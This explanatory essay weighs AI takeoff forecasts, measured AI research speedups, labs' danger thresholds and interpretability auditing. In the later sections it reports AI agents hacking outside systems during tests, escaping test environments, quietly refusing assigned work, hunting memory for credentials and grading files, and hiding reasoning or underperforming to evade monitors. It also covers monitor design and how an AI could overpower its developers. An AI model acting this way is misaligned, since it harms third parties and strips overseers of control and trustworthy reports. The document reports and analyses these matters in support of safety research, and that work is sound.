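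Lifland's new taste inputs have the opposite effect. He raised both after seeing early results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, published his inputs for the first time. The last column below is a rough calculation that keeps β at its December value and assumes M rises in line with the slope and the logarithm of the best researcher's advantage.

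| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best researcher compared with median | Each taste doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

These figures put some forecasters just above the threshold for a taste-only singularity and others just below it. None of their forecasts is as aggressive as AI 2027's.

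Halstead adjusts his takeoff forecast at both ends. Because the project had overlooked retraining for so long, he suspects that the model is missing other serial bottlenecks, so in a quarter of his runs he sets a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI. This minimum matters for validation, because nothing in the other three quarters of his runs prevents a takeoff of a few weeks. To allow for AI that speeds up chip-making, he also gives each run a maximum length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. At least a quarter of his runs therefore reach TED-AI within two years of the AC, and at least half within five, whatever the equations give.

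The project also compares actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%, depending on which measures the forecasters included and how they combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027.

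The grading covers only the years before the SC, when people still do much of the research, so the same ratio may not apply to takeoff. AI's uplift to software research, the measure closest to takeoff, is also well behind the others, partly because the forecasters now think they overestimated it at the start of the story. If the ratio did apply, the old thirteen-month takeoff would last 14 to 19 months.

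By late November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast. A reader's comment on its blog quotes dates from the August forecast pages, where Kokotajlo's median is December 2028 for a SAR and November 2028 for TED-AI. That order is odd, because an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should also match the top AI researchers, so the dates are evidently not precise to the month. The reader also describes the example run on the model's website, in which the AC arrives in November 2027 and the SAR in June 2028. For those seven months, AI would do all the coding, but the best human researchers would still be better at deciding which experiments to run.

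## Do measurements of AI's research work point to a short interval?

When these takeoff models first appeared, their values for coding uplift, research uplift and growth in research taste were mostly guesses. By late 2026, researchers had measured each in some form. The measurements vary a lot in quality, and several of the most striking come from AI companies assessing themselves.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

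In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI was saving them time, and their estimates of its effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points on average.

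METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4% less. These figures correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include zero effect.

By then the experiment had become hard to run, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take a person twenty hours but AI only two. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

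METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the one it measured, but can't tell by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweights the data to make up for the missing tasks and developers. Even under assumptions chosen to favour large effects, it estimates a speedup of only about 20%, though reweighting can't account for kinds of task that nobody submitted.

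Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The two figures differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. These jobs would have taken a long time without AI, so they raise the reported speedup, but they add little value.

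Respondents also recalled that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was measuring a slowdown among different people. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group of respondents.

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer-grained answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

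Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate of 2 for coding uplift lies between the results of the experiments and those of the staff surveys. He had seen both, so they don't independently confirm his estimate.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Infobae reported in October that Anthropic put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times in a securities filing. Slight differences in how the company counted code may explain part of this more than fivefold rise, but its research can't have sped up that much between spring and summer.

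Some of this code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job. Code also has to pass human review, which Anthropic says has become a new bottleneck, and experiments still need chips, however quickly someone writes the code.

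In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors forecast and now works at METR, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra explains that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of the speedup in labour.

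The next table applies her reasoning to several values of labour uplift, assuming that software normally accounts for half of AI progress.

| Uplift to research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would have made overall progress about 50% faster. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of progress now requires about a tenfold uplift, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report about a twelvefold uplift from its internal models.

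Estimates differ on how much labour uplift would double the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5x, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x. Anthropic had estimated that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40x. With a range this wide, little could be inferred about how fast AI is improving from even a perfect staff survey.

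### How fast is AI research moving?

Measuring how quickly the models themselves improve is more direct. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

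The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

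METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

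METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But other things can speed up AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and well before AI could do much research. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the new acceleration comes on top of that one.

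Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR took no payment, which makes its assessment more credible, but readers still have to trust its judgement in settling on 80%.

When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Perhaps the other companies haven't sped up as much.

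Google DeepMind's figures fit that last possibility. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually good performance of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

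At the end of November, however, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, but it is more recent.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) also estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. The size of the increase may also depend on where the raters set the threshold for "leading". If much of the work was just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement would have moved a lot of it above.

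According to a summary by the non-profit Globaia, METR judges that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste directly, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. To separate the choice of experiments from the coding, the model under test described each experiment in words, and another AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each run had 40 hours on one high-end chip.

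Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reaches that attempt's final score in half the chip time gets a compute multiplier of 2.

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before then, it doubled every 14 months.

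Progress is slower when measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours, regardless of how quickly the model reached it. By this measure, performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are rapidly getting better at reaching an expert's result efficiently, but are improving more slowly at surpassing it. The AI Futures Model relies on efficiency, since it defines taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. But the ability to surpass experts may matter more if reaching superintelligence takes discoveries that people would not have made.

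Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the problems may not have required any.

Two other findings count more heavily against the models:

- When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half. The sample is too small for the drop to be statistically significant, but real research rarely comes with a clean score.
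- The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An AI with this habit would be a poor choice for validating interpretability findings.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. For safety research, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about which of two proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

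Anthropic's next-step test assesses judgement in everyday research. The company found 129 moments in real working sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed a model everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

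The test includes only moments when Anthropic's researchers chose badly, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, which also shows that the judge doesn't automatically favour AI suggestions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, though with 129 cases it could be partly luck.

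### How well does AI do ordinary research work?

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

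None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a reason to be wary of figures that rely on AI judging AI, such as Anthropic's 26%.

These results are compatible with TasteVal's. A TasteVal problem comes with a goal, a score and quick feedback, while someone planning a project at Epoch AI has to decide what a good result would look like. Much of the work of training a stronger model resembles a TasteVal problem, so AI could speed up capability research a lot while remaining a mediocre research colleague.

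### Have companies met their own targets?

In October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, but whether OpenAI met the goal depends on what counts as an intern. In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Jaffe and Sherburn cite it as one of the reports that AI is automating a large amount of research inside the leading companies.

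AI from several companies had met the target by then, if an intern is someone who can carry out a well-defined experiment and report back. Epoch AI's results suggest that, two months later, AI still did not meet the target under a stricter definition, in which an intern can take on an ordinary project and finish it to a professional standard.

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, puts the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028 at around 60%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that an automated researcher was a few years away. Both see unpublished results, but they also run or helped found companies that raise money on the promise of rapid progress.

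### Which inputs does the evidence support?

The measurements support faster growth in taste than the AI Futures Project has assumed. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Kokotajlo's inputs imply a doubling about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into his version of the model, the share of runs with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend since December 2025 continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments, which nobody has shown.

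Their figure also changes the result of the test by Cunningham and colleagues, who had found that AI's help was growing too slowly for progress to sustain itself. With better experiments included, progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range of inputs, provided AI runs the whole laboratory. It would not sustain itself if a third of the research budget still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments.

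The evidence on research uplift is weaker, but it makes the lowest speedup estimates look doubtful. If Anthropic's overall rate of progress has doubled mainly because of AI, its software research is moving two to three times as fast as before. Forethought's range for the speedup from fully automated research starts at 2, which now seems too low for AI much more capable than today's. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5 for a superhuman coder looks reasonable. METR's estimate would be hard to reconcile with a computing bottleneck that limits the speedup to a factor of 2, but it would be compatible with a limit of 6.

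Cotra goes further and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR has about a year of data, enough to suggest that progress is faster but not to establish that it keeps getting faster. Nobody has yet measured the inputs that would decide whether the acceleration compounds, such as r once AI does all the research, or the limit on how far software can improve.

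The interval hasn't begun by its stricter definitions. Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the code, so AI falls short of an automated coder, and it is even further from a superhuman coder or ASARA.

Under Davidson's definition for research, the interval may well have begun, since AI only has to be able to readily do 20% of the tasks. Anthropic's 26% is above that threshold, and the 12% of code changes that Google DeepMind's AI makes without human help is below it. Neither company measured quite what Davidson had in mind, and his test is easier to pass because it includes tasks AI could take over within a year if a company made that a priority. If AI reached the threshold between February and August 2026, his median of 4.3 years would put the full automation of AI research in the second half of 2030.

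## Could AI become dangerous before it can do research?

Most takeoff models put the danger at the far end of the interval, where AI matches top experts at nearly everything or far surpasses them, but some dangers may come earlier. People could misuse AI to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, or a model could act against the company that runs it. Both may be possible before AI can run a research project. AI could also overpower human institutions in general, including the governments and armies that would try to stop it, and only this danger plausibly has to wait for superintelligence.

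### Misuse

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is far better at hacking than at AI research. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical, OpenAI's highest danger level, for hacking, but below even the lower level, High, for AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours without human guidance. That version of the browser lacked some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a test on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, Astra solved 78%, which was below the mark for High in self-improvement.

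Hacking gives quick feedback, as the TasteVal problems do, and this probably explains part of the gap. Scott Alexander had predicted on Astral Codex Ten that AI would frighten people with hacking before it did so with biological weapons. He reasoned that AI was improving quickly at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

The Critical rating is somewhat debatable. The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges.

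AI could help someone copy a known biological weapon before it can do research, because copying requires no discoveries. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill. Astra scored 56% on questions about fixing failed virology experiments, compared with about 31% for a strong human expert. But answering questions is easier than getting a novice through the real work, and OpenAI calls its High rating for biology precautionary. Designing a new weapon does take research, and Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that. The danger from new biological weapons may therefore arrive at about the same time as general research ability.

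### Which thresholds have AI companies reached?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated High makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

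Anthropic has one threshold for AI research and two for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, lists the lower weapons threshold as "likely crossed" by Mythos Preview, Anthropic's spring 2026 model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August the company was acting as though its models had crossed that threshold.

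| Company | Threshold | What the AI can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology, High | Help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | Close in June 2025; applied to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Biology, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological weapon without human help | Not reached |
| OpenAI | Hacking, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws useful in real attacks | February 2026 |
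| OpenAI | Hacking, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them | 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | AI research, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | 17 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | AI research, Critical | Fully automate AI research | Not declared |
| Anthropic | Weapons, lower | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Treated as reached by August 2026 |
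| Anthropic | Weapons, higher | Replace the rare expertise needed for new weapons | Not declared |
| Anthropic | AI research | Double the pace of AI progress | Not met in August 2026; possibly imminent in November |

The November rating comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released externally with that rating, so a model in internal use may have reached that level earlier.

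Anthropic leaves hacking out of the core threats in its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, sets thresholds for weapons and for hacking. A model reaches either one if it gives people enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework also sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework does not list the thresholds that Google's models have reached. If the company was right in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, its models were still below the first research threshold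 then.

### The interval for misuse

By OpenAI's ratings, dangerous hacking ability came first. OpenAI gave a High rating for hacking about nine months before it gave one for AI research. Even the Critical rating for hacking came eleven weeks before the High rating for AI research. Full automation of AI research, the closest equivalent to Forethought's ASARA, still hasn't happened three months after the Critical rating for hacking.

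An earlier starting point gives a figure closer to zero. If AI became able to do a fifth of research tasks between February and August 2026, dangerous hacking ability arrives somewhere between six months earlier and seven months later, depending on the exact starting date and on whether High or Critical counts as dangerous.

OpenAI chose its own thresholds, and it could have set those for hacking higher or those for research lower. But Anthropic also treated its lower weapons threshold as crossed while it still considered its research threshold unmet.

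### A model acting against its developers

To act against its developers, a model needs the skill to get around their controls and some tendency to use that skill. Neither requires the ability to improve AI. Google's earliest threshold for this danger concerns stealth and "situational awareness" (a model's ability to find and use facts about its own circumstances). A model reaches this threshold when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

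In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed related abilities, such as an AI's ability to undermine safeguards or to copy itself and gather resources, only as subjects for further research, and set no High or Critical level for them. The company therefore has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research but none for AI that escapes control, although it considers loss of control when designing safeguards.

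In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had compromised another organisation's systems. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents left test environments and entered other systems, according to a Reuters report from December 2026. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised means to complete a task, which is very different from plotting against the company. But the episode shows that a model can cause harm outside its developer's systems without any human intending it.

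*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI then built based on the incident. Without its usual safeguards, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

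Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, partly because such disclosures had made it less certain. Benzinga also reports that Claude agents at the company refused parts of an assigned task, and the people in charge didn't notice for three days. No serious harm followed, but anyone using AI for validation would want to know sooner that some of the work hadn't been done.

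AI can already cause small harms of this kind, but no model can yet do serious damage and keep its developers from stopping it.

### Overpowering human institutions

An AI trying to overpower human institutions would have to defeat people who were fighting back, probably with AI of their own. It would have to plan over months, judge people well and notice when a plan was failing, without a chance to rehearse the whole takeover. The models Epoch AI tested in November fell short even on ordinary research work, so it is hard to believe any of them could manage one.

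Open-ended research draws on many of the same skills as overpowering institutions. If those skills improve together, AI able to overpower institutions should arrive no earlier than AI that is good at research, and there could still be useful time between the two. But an enormous number of copies with excellent hacking and persuasion skills might overpower institutions despite mediocre planning. In that case, AI could seize power before it could transform safety research, as Carlsmith fears.

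The danger could also come later than superintelligence. The first superintelligent systems would depend on people to supply their data centres with electricity and spare parts, and Alexander expects that a hostile one would want its own industrial base before it killed anyone. During the Second World War, the Willow Run factory was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government's first request. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could transform industry in about a year, though Alexander is sceptical. This delay offers little protection, because an AI might persuade or deceive the people who run the factories long before it could do without them.

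### Are the present dangers under control?

A capability threshold describes what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it. In a test where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems monitor Astra's use, and at launch OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

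Anthropic restricts its Mythos models in a similar way. According to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Limited access can also give defenders a head start. Within weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important systems.

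Another reason to focus on the later danger is that society could probably recover from a terrible cyberattack but might never regain control from a hostile superintelligence. Google's security recommendations reflect this argument. Google recommends less protection against theft for a model that is dangerous at hacking, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage. It recommends the most protection for a model that fully automates AI research, because whoever had it might soon develop abilities far beyond all the other thresholds.

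This is a good argument about which danger is worse, but a less convincing reason to think the present dangers are under control, because safeguards have already lapsed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that ended in April 2026. Anthropic, which disclosed the lapse, found no evidence of misuse during it. However, WDBO, an Orlando radio station, reports that Anthropic caught users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. Limited access also protects people only until a rival releases something similar with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says defenders already find flaws faster than they can fix them.

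OpenAI also did not delay for long when its model Astra may have reached a danger threshold. In 2025, it planned to halt development at Critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and released the model 27 days after the announcement. If companies treat later thresholds the same way, safety researchers may have only weeks to produce their evidence.

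### Which dangers could interpretability help with?

Interpretability can help a little against misuse. OpenAI uses detectors that read a model's internal activity to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. Researchers can test such a detector fairly easily by running it on harmful and harmless requests and counting its mistakes. But the detector is useless against someone who has stolen the model or downloaded an equally capable one, because they can run the model without it.

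Interpretability could help much more against a model that acts against its developers. Companies currently rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to perform badly on purpose without getting caught. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra can do far more reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading the chain of thought, and interpretability is an obvious candidate.

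OpenAI already uses a simple form of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the detectors because the later stages filter them out. Missed cases are more serious, since the investigators may never see them.

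Even a fully validated interpretability finding might come too late if AI could already overpower institutions. Interpretability can reveal that a model is untrustworthy, but people must still be able to retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. The period that matters for validation therefore starts when AI can help with the research and ends when AI could stop its developers from acting on the results.

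No takeoff model estimates when that second point arrives. An AI might reach it by defeating one company's security, which is much easier than defeating the whole world, and OpenAI already rates its models Critical at hacking. This could happen well before AI matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). If so, Lifland's median of about fifteen months from automated coder to TED-AI would overstate the time available.

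## How long does it take to validate an interpretability finding?

No takeoff model estimates how long validation takes, so the best evidence comes from past cases with known dates. Researchers can audit a single model with existing tools in a few hours to several weeks. The field has taken more than a year to work out whether a new interpretability method does what its inventors hope. Nobody has yet used interpretability to show that a model is safe, so there are only forecasts of how long that would take.

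### Auditing a single model

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted aims and habits in a model. If auditors find nothing, they can't easily tell whether the model is fine or they missed something. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a test in which the researchers knew what there was to find. They trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that grade its answers, even by exploiting the graders' errors, and to keep this goal secret. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals or training data. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams had made good use of interpretability tools.

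People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Marks, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore had AI agents play it instead. Their investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it kept pursuing its first idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Five independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about half the time, but the right answer would still have to be identified among the five. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to the agents' success.

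Another of their agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, and it found seven of ten behaviours the researchers had implanted in test models. One reader of the post noticed that the agents missed a model trained to deliberately do poor research, which is a problem for anyone hoping to hand validation to AI.

A later auditing game gives the clearest timing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts using all the usual methods. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right.

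The agent's own summary had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but thousands of other transcripts obscured this evidence when it wrote its report and averaged its scores. Bowman found those two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The two hours don't include the time the agent needed, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The audit also covered only behaviour, so it doesn't show how long interpretability work would take.

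Catching three saboteurs out of three is weak evidence that a method would catch the next one. A method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that a method detects at least 99%, auditors would have to catch about 300 in a row. Anthropic built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, partly because researchers still didn't know which auditing tools were worth using. Catching all 56 would support a detection rate of at least about 95%, if the models count as independent tests. But implanted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident, and testing more models with implanted behaviours wouldn't settle that.

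### What auditors found in a day and in six weeks

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a 24-hour review that the company held before allowing widespread internal use of the model. Anthropic had never held a model back for such a review before, but early signs of this model's ability worried it enough to do so. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic released the model to its staff on 24 February.

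The review missed the most worrying behaviour. In the following weeks, early versions of the model caused a few dozen significant incidents. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task, so it searched the memory of a running program for them. Anthropic explains that its automated auditor doesn't imitate very long working sessions well, and that the review focused on the most blatant failures because the deadline was short. The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At that rate, testers would need at least 30,000 realistic responses for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt.

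Anthropic published the full assessment six weeks after the internal release. It had taken many hundreds of hours of expert time and included a good deal of interpretability work. The researchers picked out patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent concepts such as deception, and flagged training transcripts where one of these patterns was unusually strong. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. For example, a pattern labelled "strategic manipulation" led them to a session in which the model had searched for the files that would be used to grade it.

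The researchers also tested whether such patterns cause bad behaviour. They took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. They artificially strengthened a pattern to see whether destructive actions became more or less common. Strengthening patterns linked to breaking rules sometimes made a destructive action more likely, and sometimes made the model identify the problem and stop. A monitor that treated these patterns as a simple sign of bad intent would therefore have misclassified some of them.

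This is real validation, done within a few weeks, but it covers only part of what a safety decision would need. The experiments used early versions of one model, and Anthropic cautions that the final version may behave differently. The experiments also didn't measure how often the model does something destructive while the patterns are inactive.

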